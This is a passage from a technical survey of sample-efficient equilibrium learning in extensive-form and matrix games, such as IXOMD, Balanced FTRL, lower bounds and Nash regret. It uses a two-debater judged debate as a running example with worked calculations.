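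3. She works backwards from the verdict. At the closing statement, the estimated value of statistics is 4.35 and that of the anecdote is 0. Her current strategy would have earned 0.4 × 4.35 = 1.74. Statistics therefore gains 2.61 in regret, and the anecdote loses 1.74.
4. At the opening, she multiplies the weight by the 0.4 probability that her current strategy would have followed cost with statistics. Cost is then worth 1.74, safety 0, and her current mix 0.87. Cost gains 0.87 in regret and safety loses 0.87.
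5. She adds these numbers to her running totals, applies regret matching at both information sets, and updates her average policy.

The opening gets a smaller update than the closing statement because Alice's usual strategy often wouldn't have closed with statistics. The regrets for safety and the anecdote fall even though she played neither. With these payoffs, a defeat would have changed nothing because its weight is zero. If we subtract 1/2 from every payoff, as in the running example, Alice learns from both wins and defeats.

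Bob's probabilities cancel in step 2 only because he plays his current strategy while Alice explores. So if both players learn this way, each player's update needs a separate debate in which only that player explores.

Exploration is necessary because regret matching often gives an argument zero probability. An exploration rate of 0.6 worked well in all four games Lanctot and colleagues tested, and they concluded that some bias towards likely outcomes helps. Their worst-case bound on average regret does not capture this benefit. The bound is inversely proportional to the smallest probability of sampling any complete play, which suggests exploring as evenly as possible.

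### What the noise does to the guarantee

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, separated the learning rule from the estimator. Any regret-minimising algorithm can receive any unbiased estimate in place of the true payoffs. Let R be Alice's true regret against some fixed strategy, and let R̃ be the regret calculated from the estimates. With probability at least 1 − p,

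R ≤ R̃ + (M + M̃) · √(2T · log(1/p)),

where M is the range of true payoffs and M̃ the range of estimated ones. The difference between true and estimated regret averages zero in each episode, so over T episodes the errors largely cancel and their total grows like √T. For outcome sampling, M̃ is the payoff range divided by the smallest probability with which Alice herself plays any line. Bob's probabilities no longer matter. The dependence on p also improves on the 2009 analysis, which had √(1/p) in place of √log(1/p). For a failure probability of one in a million, that factor falls from 1,000 to about 3.7.

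The inequality holds for one comparison strategy fixed in advance, but the exploitability gap depends on whichever strategy turns out best after all the verdicts are in. Covering all N of Alice's complete plans at once changes log(1/p) to log(N/p), and the paper's bound on the gap omits the added log N. With 1,000 plans, uniform sampling and p = 0.05, it takes about 8 billion debates to reduce the error term to 0.05 per debate. This figure is very pessimistic because the inequality uses the estimate's range of 1,000 rather than its standard deviation of 22. Farina and colleagues also give a version based on variance, which would require far fewer debates here.

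One way to shrink the range is external sampling, which Lanctot and colleagues also introduced. It samples Bob's moves but tries all of Alice's. The estimates then have the same range as the payoffs, but one update in the running example requires 1,000 verdicts, and Bob's strategy must stay fixed while the judge gives them. Another way is to average several plays. Farina and colleagues averaged 100 plays for each estimate in their outcome-sampling experiments, because two of their three algorithms seemed sensitive to the size of the learning steps.

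The bounds so far assume that Alice's smallest probability stays away from zero. *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) examines what happens when she discovers the tree only by playing and cannot hold her opponent's strategy fixed. Exploring separately at each turn works badly because the range of her estimates grows exponentially with the number of turns. With an exploration rate of 0.6 and ten arguments per turn, a neglected argument has probability 0.06 and a line of three has probability 0.000216, so a single estimate can reach 4,630. Exploring also makes Alice lose some debates that she could have won by playing her best strategy.

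Farina and Sandholm use a different kind of exploration, which Bai and colleagues describe as favouring larger subgames, and prove that regret grows no faster than T^(3/4) with high probability. The exponent comes from balancing exploration against noise. If Alice explores a fraction β of the time, exploration adds about βT to her regret and noise adds about √T/β. These are equal at β = T^(−1/4), where each is T^(3/4). The gap therefore shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many debates, compared with four times under a √T bound.

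### Implicit exploration

Guarantees on expected regret are easier to prove, and earlier algorithms had achieved √T expected regret. Farina and Sandholm point out that such a guarantee is not enough to ensure convergence to equilibrium. Suppose that in half of all training runs, Alice would have won 1,000 more debates than she did by always arguing cost, and 1,000 fewer by always arguing safety. In the other half, the reverse is true. Her regret against either fixed argument averages zero over the runs, but her regret in every run is 1,000, because one of the two arguments would have won that many more debates. A useful guarantee has to bound regret within a run, against the best fixed strategy for that run.

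Unbiased estimates make such a guarantee hard to get because nothing limits their size. Fiegel and colleagues consider their variance too large for acceptable high-probability bounds. Implicit exploration solves this with a small positive constant γ in the denominator:

ℓ̃(s) = L / (x(s) + γ) if Alice played s, and ℓ̃(s) = 0 otherwise.

No estimate can now exceed 1/γ, but the estimates are biased, because the mean of ℓ̃(s) is ℓ(s) · x(s)/(x(s) + γ), which is less than ℓ(s). With γ = 0.01, the average estimate is 98% of the true loss for a line that Alice plays half the time, but only 9% for one that she plays once in a thousand debates. Rarely played lines therefore look better than they are, and she returns to them more often than she otherwise would. *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) used this estimator to get high-probability bounds for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses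 from a list of options. Standard methods with such bounds forced the learner to choose at random in a number of rounds at least on the order of √T, even when many of the options were bad.

The proof that the estimates rarely run too high is short. When Alice plays s and loses, 2γ · ℓ̃(s) equals 2γ/(x(s) + γ), which is at most log(1 + 2γ/x(s)). In all other cases both estimates are zero. So in every case

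exp(2γ · ℓ̃(s)) ≤ 1 + 2γ · ℓ̂(s).

Because ℓ̂ is unbiased, the right-hand side has mean 1 + 2γ · ℓ(s), which is at most exp(2γ · ℓ(s)). Hence exp(2γ · (ℓ̃(s) − ℓ(s))) has a mean of at most 1 in each episode, whatever happened earlier, and the product over T episodes also has a mean of at most 1. A non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

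Σₜ [ℓ̃ₜ(s) − ℓₜ(s)] ≤ log(1/δ) / (2γ).

The right-hand side does not depend on T, so with γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the estimates for a given line overstate its total loss by at most 150, however many debates Alice plays. Extending the guarantee to all 1,000 lines at once raises the limit only to about 495. Without γ there is no such limit, because one unlucky debate on a very rare line can add any amount to the estimate.

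Kozuno and colleagues carried this argument over to game trees in an algorithm called IXOMD, for implicit exploration online mirror descent. They split Alice's regret into three parts:

- Her own play can look better than it was, because the estimates are biased downwards. Apart from a random fluctuation that doesn't depend on γ, this adds at most γTXA, where X is the number of her information sets.
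- The best fixed strategy can look worse than it was. By the inequality above, this adds at most Xι/(2γ), where ι = log(3HXA/δ) and H is the number of moves she makes.
- The learning rule has some regret even if one takes the estimates at face value.

Raising γ increases the first part and reduces the second. They balance at γ = √(ι/(2TA)), where each equals X√(TAι/2). The bias therefore shrinks as the planned number of episodes grows, and total regret grows like √T with high probability. Together with IXOMD's fast updates, this bound solved an open problem. The bound holds even if an adversary picks a new opponent and a new game in each episode.

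### One update by hand

Mirror descent picks the strategy that minimises the sum of η times the estimated loss and a penalty for moving away from the current strategy, where the learning rate η controls the step size. In IXOMD the penalty is the sum of the changes at every information set, each weighted by the probability that Alice's own moves lead there under the new strategy. This penalty makes the update easy to calculate backwards from the end of the debate.

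In the same two-turn debate, Alice has probability 0.5 of opening on cost and then probability 0.4 of closing with statistics. She plays this line, which has probability 0.2, and loses. IXOMD allows a loss at every move, but here the only loss comes from the verdict, so the loss at the opening is zero. Let η = 0.1.

Without γ, the estimated loss is 1/0.2 = 5, and the weight of statistics shrinks by a factor of exp(−0.1 × 5) = 0.607. The weights at the closing statement now add up to

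Z = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.607 = 0.843.

Dividing the weights by Z makes them add up to 1 again, and the probability of statistics falls from 0.4 to 0.243/0.843 = 0.288. At the opening, the weight of cost is multiplied by Z and becomes 0.5 × 0.843 = 0.421. Safety keeps its weight of 0.5, so the probability of cost falls to 0.421/0.921 = 0.457. With γ = 0.05, the estimated loss is 1/0.25 = 4, and the same steps give slightly smaller changes.

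| | Before | After, without γ | After, with γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss of the line played | – | 5 | 4 |
| Probability of opening on cost | 0.500 | 0.457 | 0.465 |
| Probability of statistics after cost | 0.400 | 0.288 | 0.309 |

Alice's closing statement after a safety opening does not change, because she did not reach that information set.

The constant γ has little effect on the estimate for a common line but a large effect on the estimate for a rare one. Suppose Alice opens on cost with probability 0.05 and then closes with statistics with probability 0.02. She plays this line about once in a thousand debates, and this time she loses. Without γ, the estimated loss is 1,000, and the weight of statistics shrinks by a factor of exp(−100), which cuts its probability from 0.02 to less than one in 10^45. Statistics would regain its old odds only after the anecdote's estimated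 losses added up to 1,000, which takes about 2,000 debates if the anecdote loses half the time. With γ = 0.05, the estimated loss is 1/0.051 = 19.6, and the probability of statistics falls to 0.003. That is still a sharp drop for one verdict, but Alice can recover from it much sooner.

The theorem's settings are far more conservative. For the running example with hidden arguments, with a million debates and δ = 0.05, they are γ ≈ 0.0008 and η ≈ 0.00024. The largest possible estimate is then about 1,280, and a single defeat can reduce an argument's probability by at most about 26%.

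A different penalty can make γ unnecessary. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) keeps the plain unbiased estimate but uses a penalty based on −log of each probability, which rises steeply near zero. In a game with one move per player, and ignoring an extra stabilising term in the algorithm, a defeat divides the probability of the losing move by about 1 + η, however rare the move was. With η = 0.1, an argument's probability falls from 0.02 to about 0.018. The estimate can still be very large, but it changes the strategy only slightly, and the paper proves a high-probability guarantee without adding bias to the estimate. Some neural methods avoid importance weights entirely.

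## Matching upper and lower bounds on the number of games

Alice has X information sets with A arguments at each, and Bob has Y information sets with B arguments at each. With IXOMD, Alice's regret after T debates is of order X√(AT), and the exploitability gap falls to ε after about (X²A + Y²B)/ε² debates. An earlier mirror-descent algorithm by Gabriele Farina, Robin Schmucker and Tuomas Sandholm used plain importance weighting, and Bai and colleagues calculated from its regret bound that it needs on the order of (X⁴A³ + Y⁴B³)/ε² debates. Bai and colleagues also gave an algorithm that needs only on the order of (XA + YB)/ε² debates, and proved that no algorithm can do better on every game.

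In the running example, when arguments are visible and each debater makes three statements, Bob has 101,010 information sets. If we ignore constants, logarithms and factors for the length of the game, the three rates at ε = 0.1 are about 10^25, 10^13 and 10^8 debates.

### Balanced exploration

The last improvement came from treating large and small parts of the game tree differently. Suppose Alice can open with an argument about cost or one about safety. Bob has nine possible objections to the cost argument and one to the safety argument, and Alice can answer each objection in two ways. At her second turn she has ten information sets, nine of which follow the cost opening. If she explores by choosing each opening half the time, and Bob picks each of his available objections equally often, she faces the safety objection in 50% of debates and each cost objection in under 6%.

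The balanced exploration policy for a given turn chooses each earlier move with probability proportional to the number of that turn's information sets below it, and chooses uniformly from that turn on. In this example, it opens on cost 90% of the time, so Alice faces each of the ten objections in 10% of debates. A game in which she makes H moves has H such policies, one for each turn.

Write μ(x, a) for the product of Alice's move probabilities up to and including move a at information set x, and μ\*(x, a) for the same product under the balanced policy for that turn. For every strategy μ that Alice could use,

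Σ μ(x, a) / μ\*(x, a) = (number of information sets at that turn) × A,

where the sum covers all information sets and moves at the turn. In the example it is always 20. If Alice always opens on cost, each of nine information sets contributes 1/(0.9 × 0.5). If she always opens on safety, a single one contributes 1/(0.1 × 0.5). With uniform exploration in the denominator, these two strategies would give 36 and 4. The sum measures how hard it is to estimate a strategy's losses from exploratory play, and balancing makes all strategies equally hard.

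Balanced Online Mirror Descent (Balanced OMD) is IXOMD with two changes. It replaces the constant γ in the loss estimate with γ · μ\*(x, a), and it measures the distance between a new strategy μ and the current one ν by

D(μ, ν) = Σ [μ(x, a) / μ\*(x, a)] · log[μ(a|x) / ν(a|x)],

summed over all turns, where μ(a|x) is the probability of choosing a at x. IXOMD uses the same formula without μ\*. Alice never actually plays the balanced policy. She plays her current strategy, and μ\* only affects how she updates it.

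One of the two errors that implicit exploration introduces makes Alice's own play look better than it is. Under IXOMD, this error can add as much as γTXA to her regret. With γ · μ\*, the estimates of her losses at each turn are too low by at most γ times the expected loss of the balanced policy, which is at most 1 because the balanced policy is itself a strategy. Over H turns and T debates, the error therefore adds at most γHT, with no factor of X, apart from a random fluctuation.

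The bound on the other error, for the best fixed strategy, rises from Xι/(2γ) to XAι/γ, where ι is a logarithmic term. Choosing γ to balance the two errors gives a total of order X√(ATι) in the old version and √(HXATι) in the new one. The learning rule's own regret must also improve, which Bai and colleagues call the hardest step of their proof. With high probability, total regret is then at most of order √(H³XATι), so H³(XA + YB)/ε² debates are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

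In the running example, all arguments have equally many continuations, so the balanced policy is uniform. The reweighting still changes how fast a debater learns at different turns. Suppose neither debater hears the other, they plan to play a million debates, and Alice loses the first. With the settings from the two theorems, IXOMD reduces the weight of her closing argument by about 13%, her second argument by 1.3% and her opening by 0.13%. Balanced OMD reduces all three by about 0.9%.

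### Balanced CFR

Counterfactual regret minimisation can use the same idea. In each round of Balanced CFR, Alice plays H debates, one for each of her H statements, while Bob's strategy stays fixed. In the first debate she explores only in her opening statement, in the second she explores in her first two statements, and so on, and she follows her current strategy for her remaining statements. Bob then does the same while Alice's strategy stays fixed. If each debater makes three statements, a round takes six debates.

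Under balanced exploration, the probability that Alice makes the moves leading to a given choice at turn h is at least 1/(X_h · A), where X_h is the number of her information sets at that turn. This limits the size of the importance-weighted estimates. Balanced CFR needs about H³(XA + YB)/ε² rounds, or H⁴(XA + YB)/ε² debates, whereas the best earlier guarantee for this family of algorithms grew like 1/ε⁴. At each information set, this version uses Hedge, which lowers an argument's weight exponentially in its estimated loss. Bai and colleagues prove a bound larger by a factor of A when regret matching replaces Hedge.

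The guarantee covers the strategies the algorithm stores, not the exploratory ones it plays. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) cites this as a drawback of the whole CFR family, which does not guarantee a bound on actual regret. This matters if the debates played during training also have to be good, but not if the developer only wants a good final pair of strategies.

### Balanced FTRL and Adaptive FTRL

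Fiegel and colleagues removed most of the remaining dependence on the length of the game. Their algorithms use follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), in which the learner starts each episode by picking the strategy that minimises its total estimated loss so far plus a penalty. Mirror descent instead penalises distance from the previous strategy.

Balanced FTRL computes its penalty using an imaginary opponent, who sends Alice to each possible next information set with probability proportional to the number of moves in the subtree that starts there. Multiplying these probabilities by Alice's own gives a probability distribution over everything she might do at a given turn, and the penalty is based on that distribution's entropy. Ideally, Alice would use Bob's real probabilities, but she doesn't know them, and the imaginary ones give an acceptable bound whatever Bob does.

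With this penalty, the number of episodes needed is about H times the total number of actions, divided by ε². If every information set offers the same number of moves, the factor H disappears as well. In that case the number of information sets grows at least exponentially with depth, and the algorithm can use learning rates that shrink at a matching pace. The version with the best guarantee uses Tsallis entropy but must solve an optimisation problem over the whole strategy after every episode. A version with Shannon entropy updates the strategy only at the information sets visited in the last episode, and its guarantee is almost as good.

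All of these balanced methods need the shape of Alice's tree in advance, though not the payoffs or the chance probabilities. Alice knows the shape from the rules in the running example, but not in a debate where she cannot list Bob's possible objections beforehand. Adaptive FTRL works without this knowledge by estimating how often Bob and chance make each information set reachable. When Alice reaches one, she adds roughly 1/μ(x, a) to a running total for the move she made there, and her learning rate falls as the totals grow. She therefore takes smaller steps in situations that Bob brings about often, and can still take large ones in situations that are new to her. Adaptive FTRL's bound on the number of games has an extra factor of H, and Fiegel and colleagues leave open whether that factor is necessary.

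The table omits constant and logarithmic factors. Its last column gives the value of each rate for the running example with visible arguments, where H = d = 3 and ε = 0.1.

| Algorithm | Source | Episodes needed | Tree known beforehand? | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IXOMD | Kozuno and colleagues | H²(X²A + Y²B)/ε² | No | 9.3 × 10^13 |
| Balanced CFR | Bai and colleagues | H⁴(XA + YB)/ε² | Yes | 9.0 × 10^9 |
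| Balanced OMD | Bai and colleagues | H³(XA + YB)/ε² | Yes | 3.0 × 10^9 |
| Adaptive FTRL | Fiegel and colleagues | H²(XA + YB)/ε² | No | 1.0 × 10^9 |
| Balanced FTRL | Fiegel and colleagues | H(XA + YB)/ε² | Yes | 3.3 × 10^8 |
| Balanced FTRL, equal number of moves everywhere | Fiegel and colleagues | (XA + YB)/ε² | Yes | 1.1 × 10^8 |

These algorithms can use a separate payoff after every move if the game provides one. Maiti, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs*, studied a learner who chooses a path through a network and sees only its total loss. They gave the first computationally efficient algorithm whose high-probability regret is close to the best possible. They also applied it to extensive-form games, where its regret grows like √(ZT log N), up to further logarithmic factors. Here Z is the number of endings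 in the learner's own tree and N is the number of the learner's complete plans. In the running example with hidden arguments, Z and N are both 1,000, so Z log N is several times larger than XA, which is 1,110. Seeing only the total does little harm in this example, and in a debate the two kinds of feedback are the same because the verdict is the only payoff.

### Why no algorithm can do better on every game

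The lower bound comes from a game in which the judge ignores Bob. Alice makes H arguments in a row, each chosen from A options, so she has K = A^H possible sequences. Every sequence wins with probability 1/2, except for one secret sequence that wins with probability 1/2 + Δ.

If the learner plays T debates in a game that has no secret line, the average line gets T/K of them. This game differs from the one with a secret line only when Alice plays that line, and the learner needs about 1/Δ² verdicts on it to tell a win rate of 1/2 + Δ from one of 1/2. If T/K is much smaller than 1/Δ², then for most choices of secret line the learner sees almost the same verdicts in both games and ends up with almost the same strategy.

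In the game without a secret line, the final strategy can play at most one line more than half the time. If one of the other rarely played lines is made the secret one, the learner will probably still play it no more than half the time, and so loses at least Δ/2. Setting Δ = 2ε makes this loss at least ε, so reliable learning requires on the order of K/ε² debates. Since XA is between K and 2K in this tree, the bound is also on the order of XA/ε². To extend the bound to Bob, the proof gives the secret line to whichever player has the larger tree.

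Bai and colleagues prove the bound for the expected gap, and Fiegel and colleagues extend it to algorithms that only have to succeed with probability 1 − δ, which adds a factor of log(1/(4δ)). The argument also works when verdicts are deterministic, because a hidden random draw at the start of the game can make the payoffs look random to the players.

The difficulty comes from the single payoff at the end. Alice gets no credit for having two of the three arguments right, so each wrong line she tries rules out only itself. If the judge scored each argument separately and each correct one raised its own score, she could test the ten options at each turn, comparing 30 options instead of 1,000 lines. A debate with only a final verdict gives the same feedback as the worst case in the theory.

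The extra factor of H in the table for Balanced FTRL also has a matching lower bound, but it comes from a game unlike debate. Alice has a choice only at the start and then receives the same reward H times, so her total payoff can reach H while ε stays the same. If the payoffs are rescaled to total at most 1, as in debate, this game gives a weaker bound than the game with the secret line.

### Episode counts for the running example

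Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best general rate is the total number of information-set actions divided by ε². At ε = 0.1, this is 100 times the totals in the earlier table.

| What the debaters hear | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every earlier statement | 1.1 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^10 |
| Nothing from the other debater | 2.2 × 10^5 | 2.2 × 10^6 |

Judging 1.1 × 10^8 debates at five minutes each would take humans more than nine million hours. Adding one statement per debater multiplies the number of debates needed by about 100 when arguments are visible and by 10 when they are hidden.

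Constants and logarithms make the guaranteed numbers much larger. The regret bound for Balanced FTRL with Shannon entropy has explicit constants. At d = 3 and 95% confidence, it gives about 2.8 × 10^11 debates with visible arguments and 4.5 × 10^8 with hidden ones, including the factor H. That many debates are sufficient, but the algorithm may need far fewer.

With visible arguments, exhaustive testing is much simpler than Balanced FTRL and has a better guarantee. The running example has a million transcripts, fewer than its 1,111,110 information-set actions. Suppose a developer makes the two debaters cooperate to produce every transcript, has each one judged about 3,500 times, and computes an equilibrium from the observed win rates. With 95% confidence, every win rate is within 0.05 of the truth, so the gap is at most 0.1. This takes 3.5 × 10^9 debates, about 80 times fewer than Balanced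 FTRL's guarantee requires. With hidden arguments, there are still a million transcripts but only 2,220 information-set actions, and Balanced FTRL needs about an eighth as many debates as exhaustive testing. This advantage grows tenfold with each additional statement.

The counts also show how much information the learner loses by seeing only the verdict. Soleymani, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tropical Gaussian Anticoncentration* that, with full feedback, the best possible regret against an arbitrary opponent grows like √(T log N) when T is large enough. Existing algorithms achieve this rate. N is again the number of the learner's complete plans, counting plans as the same if they differ only in situations that they themselves rule out. With visible arguments, Alice has 10^111 such plans and Bob has 10^1110, but the logarithms of these numbers are only about 256 and 2,556. That corresponds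 to about 2.8 × 10^5 rounds at ε = 0.1, roughly 400 times fewer than under outcome feedback. However, each of those rounds could require verdicts on all million transcripts.

### Does the hard game fit inside a visible debate?

For games with the same number of moves everywhere, Fiegel and colleagues' version of the lower bound requires a player to have at least (A^H − 1)/(A − 1) information sets and fewer than twice that number. With A = 10 and H = 3, the range is 111 to 221. Each debater in the debate with hidden arguments has exactly 111, so the hard game fits. The rate of 2.2 × 10^5 is therefore correct for the worst judge, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

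With visible arguments, Alice has 10,101 information sets and Bob has 101,010, far outside the range. The game with a secret line still exists in this tree, because a judge can ignore Bob whether or not Alice hears him. But it still has only 1,000 lines, so the proof establishes a lower bound on the order of 10^5 episodes for some visible debates, not 1.1 × 10^8.

A different judge gives a stronger bound. Suppose that for each of Alice's 1,000 lines, exactly one of Bob's ten possible final replies lowers her chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/2 − 2ε, and nothing else in the debate matters. If Bob plays the right reply less than half the time against even one line, Alice can switch to that line, and the gap exceeds ε. Bob therefore has to solve 1,000 separate problems with ten options each, and he learns about at most one of them per debate. This takes on the order of 10,000/ε² debates, or 10^6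 at ε = 0.1. Bai and colleagues mention a similar construction, in which a learner makes one choice in each of X unrelated situations.

For visible debates with d = 3, the worst case therefore lies between about 10^6 and 10^8 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. When verdicts have no noise, searching the tree in random order takes at most about 80,000 of the million verdicts, which suggests that a method designed for visible arguments would need fewer than 10^8 episodes.

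### What the bounds imply about a particular debate

The upper bound holds for every judge, so a developer who uses Balanced FTRL doesn't have to know what the judge prefers. The lower bound means that for each algorithm there is some game of the given size on which it needs that many episodes. On a particular game, such as a debate about closing a bridge, it may need fewer.

The hard game differs from most plausible debates in two ways. First, the secret line's advantage is tiny, chosen to be just large enough to matter at the required precision. If the line won every time, Alice would still have to try about 500 lines on average before finding it, but she would need only a few debates on each, for a total of thousands at most instead of a hundred thousand. Second, and more important for long debates, the quality of a line in the hard game is unrelated to the quality of similar lines. Real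 judges who like an argument about repair costs usually also like it when it comes second instead of first, or is worded slightly differently.

The lower bound applies to every learning method, including neural networks, when nothing is assumed about the judge. A network can need fewer debates only if the real judge's preferences match how the network generalises. Otherwise, a larger network or a better optimiser will not remove the dependence on XA.

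The rates are also an unreliable guide to choosing an algorithm, because they describe each algorithm's guarantee on its worst-case game. On small poker and dice games, Fiegel and colleagues found that tuned versions of IXOMD, Balanced OMD and both FTRL algorithms performed about equally well.

### Judges who change, and games with more players

All of these bounds compare the learner with one fixed strategy. If developers retrain the judge halfway through, the strategy that was best overall may have been mediocre in both halves. Pasteris, Savani and Turocy (2026), in *Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game*, instead compare the learner with a sequence of strategies. Their algorithm, TrackEFG, works much like Balanced OMD, but after each episode it mixes a small amount of uniform play into the strategy at every information set it just visited. This prevents any argument's probability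 from becoming so small that the learner would take very long to return to it.

If the comparison sequence consists of K stretches, each with a fixed strategy, and the learner knows K, expected regret is of order √(K · H · XA · T), up to logarithms. For ten stretches over a million debates, the mixture contains one part uniform play in 100,000. The learner needs ten times as many debates as with a single stretch to reach the same regret per debate. Like Balanced OMD, TrackEFG requires the tree in advance and has fast updates.

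The theorem assumes that everything the learner faces was fixed before the first episode. This allows for a schedule of judge updates that doesn't depend on how the debates go, but not for an opponent who is learning at the same time. The theorem alone therefore does not show that two debaters using TrackEFG would approach equilibrium.

Bounds linear in X also hold for learning correlated equilibria, in which the players' strategies may depend on shared random signals, in games with more than two players. Cross-examination is such a game if each copy of a debater is treated as a separate player. Bai and colleagues prove bounds of this kind, as do Song, Mei and Bai (2022) in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*. Correlated equilibria need not be Nash equilibria, and computing a Nash equilibrium with more than two players is believed to be intractable.

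## Games that are easier than the worst case

Suppose the secret line behind the lower bound won 90% of debates and the other 999 lines won 50%. Ruling out a line whose win rate is Δ below the best takes on the order of 1/Δ² debates, which is about six here because Δ = 0.4. Ignoring logarithms, about 6,000 debates would then be enough to find the secret line, however small ε is, compared with ten million at the worst-case rate for ε = 0.01.

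An instance-dependent bound is one that uses payoff gaps like Δ, which describe the particular game. For a single learner choosing among n options, where option i is worse than the best by Δᵢ, Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, cite the standard result. Up to small factors, the learner needs

Σ min(1/ε², 1/Δᵢ²) · log(1/δ)

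samples, summed over the options other than the best, and no method needs fewer.

Debate might have large gaps. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, an honest strategy could beat every dishonest one by a wide margin, giving both debaters a clear best strategy. Proving that honesty is a dominant strategy would not show that the gap is large, though, because a dominant strategy can be better by only a tiny amount.

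### One choice each

Most instance-dependent theorems are about matrix games, in which each player makes one choice without seeing the other's, and a table gives the expected payoff for each pair of choices. The running example with hidden arguments is a matrix game in which Alice's 1,000 lines are the rows, Bob's are the columns, and each of the million transcripts is a cell.

A pure equilibrium is a single cell. Alice cannot gain by moving to another row in the same column, and Bob cannot gain by moving to another column in the same row, so checking it involves only 1,998 other cells. Write Δ(i) for what Alice loses by switching to line i while Bob keeps to his equilibrium line, and Δ′(j) for what Bob loses by switching to line j. An algorithm called Midsearch, which Arnab Maiti and colleagues published in 2024, finds the cell in about

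Σ 1/Δ(i)² + Σ 1/Δ′(j)²

debates, as Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*. If every switch costs 0.2, that is about 50,000 debates, and the answer is the exact equilibrium. The worst-case rate for the same debate is 2.2 × 10^5 at ε = 0.1 and 2.2 × 10^7 at ε = 0.01.

Midsearch controls both debaters, but Ito and colleagues proved a similar result for uncoupled learners who see only their own noisy payoffs. Both debaters use Tsallis-INF, a version of follow-the-regularised-leader with importance-weighted estimates, and the theorem assumes that the game has a unique equilibrium, which is pure.

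The proof depends on a feature of self-play. Let S be the expected total cost, over T debates, of all the times either debater strays from the equilibrium line, counting Δ(i) or Δ′(j) each time. Because the game is zero-sum, S equals the sum of the two debaters' regrets against their equilibrium lines. Tsallis-INF keeps Alice's regret below a constant C times

Σₜ Σᵢ √(xₜ(i)/t),

where i runs over her other lines and xₜ(i) is the probability that she plays line i in debate t. This limit tightens as she settles on the equilibrium line. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the double sum is at most about √(ω · S · log T), where ω = Σ 1/Δ(i). With ω′ as the same sum for Bob,

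S ≤ C(√ω + √ω′) · √(S · log T), and therefore S ≤ C²(√ω + √ω′)² · log T.

Regret therefore grows like log T rather than √T, and the exploitability gap of the average policies shrinks like (log T)/T. Halving ε roughly doubles the number of debates needed instead of quadrupling it. Ito and colleagues also proved that no reasonable algorithm can improve on the logarithmic rate, even if it controls both debaters. To identify the equilibrium cell, Tsallis-INF needs at most about 32 (√1000) times as many debates as the optimum, and in the example with equal gaps it needs about as many as the optimum.

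Confirming a pure equilibrium still requires some debates played away from it. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* that replaying one pair of choices reveals only that pair's payoff. The pair's exploitability gap depends on how other choices do against each half of the pair, and those combinations may be far from equilibrium. If two debaters stopped lying altogether, they could not measure how well lies do against honest play.

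### Mixed equilibria

When the equilibrium is mixed, large gaps help less. In the simultaneous bridge debate, suppose Alice argues cost 55% of the time and Bob rebuts cost 55% of the time. Alice wins 49.7% of debates, 0.3 percentage points below the value of the game (her win rate when both play optimally). But the exploitability gap is 0.06, because each debater could gain about three points by switching strategy. The error in Alice's win rate is proportional to the product of the two debaters' errors in their mixes, whereas the exploitability gap is proportional to the sum.

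The 2023 sample-complexity results of Maiti and colleagues reflect this difference. They cover games with two choices per player and a unique mixed equilibrium, in which both players see each other's moves and a noisy payoff. For the table of payoffs a, b in the first row and c, d in the second, let D = a − b − c + d, and let Δ be the smallest difference between two payoffs in the same row or column. Finding strategies whose payoff is within ε of the value takes on the order of

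min{1/ε², max{1/Δ², 1/(ε|D|)}}

debates. For the bridge debate at ε = 0.01, that is 83 instead of 10,000. An ε-equilibrium still takes a number that grows like 1/ε² as ε shrinks, although the constant depends on the game. Their methods extend to games in which one player has more than two choices, but they left the general case open.

Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, found the same division for tables of any finite size. Their learner plays every cell once. In each later round it draws a random payoff table that is plausible given the results so far, plays an equilibrium of that table, and updates its estimate for the one cell it observed. The exploitability gap summed over T rounds is of order √T in expectation, and of order log T if the equilibrium is pure. The √T term comes from errors in the mixing probabilities, and the log T term comes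 from ruling out choices that the equilibrium never uses.

The theorem assumes a unique equilibrium, one learner who controls both players and sees both moves, and payoffs with Gaussian noise of known variance. Binary verdicts do not have Gaussian noise. In the running example, the learner would also need a million debates to play every cell once before it used any of the samples.

### Guarantees against any opponent

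Other results bound a learner's losses against an arbitrary opponent. They measure these losses by Nash regret, which is T times the value of the game minus the learner's total payoff over T rounds. In *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023) showed that standard methods such as Hedge and mirror descent can have Nash regret of order √T even in a game with two choices each, large gaps and full feedback. In their example, the learner's two choices are equally good when the opponent mixes evenly. The opponent shifts away from the even mix by an amount proportional to 1/√T, which is too small for the learner to detect in T rounds. The learner loses about that much per round, which adds up to order √T.

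Their own algorithm uses the opponent's observed moves to correct its strategy, and its Nash regret is polylogarithmic, meaning that the regret grows like a power of log T. With outcome feedback, they proved this only for games in which each player has two choices. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, September 2026) extended the result to every finite matrix game, with Nash regret of order log² T. This holds even if the equilibrium is not unique and the opponent adapts to the learner's strategy. The learner must see the opponent's moves, which a debate transcript would show.

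Without that information, no learner can guarantee Nash regret of lower order than √T in general. Games with a strict pure equilibrium, where either player would do worse by switching, are an exception. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that Tsallis-INF has Nash regret of order log T in these games against any opponent.

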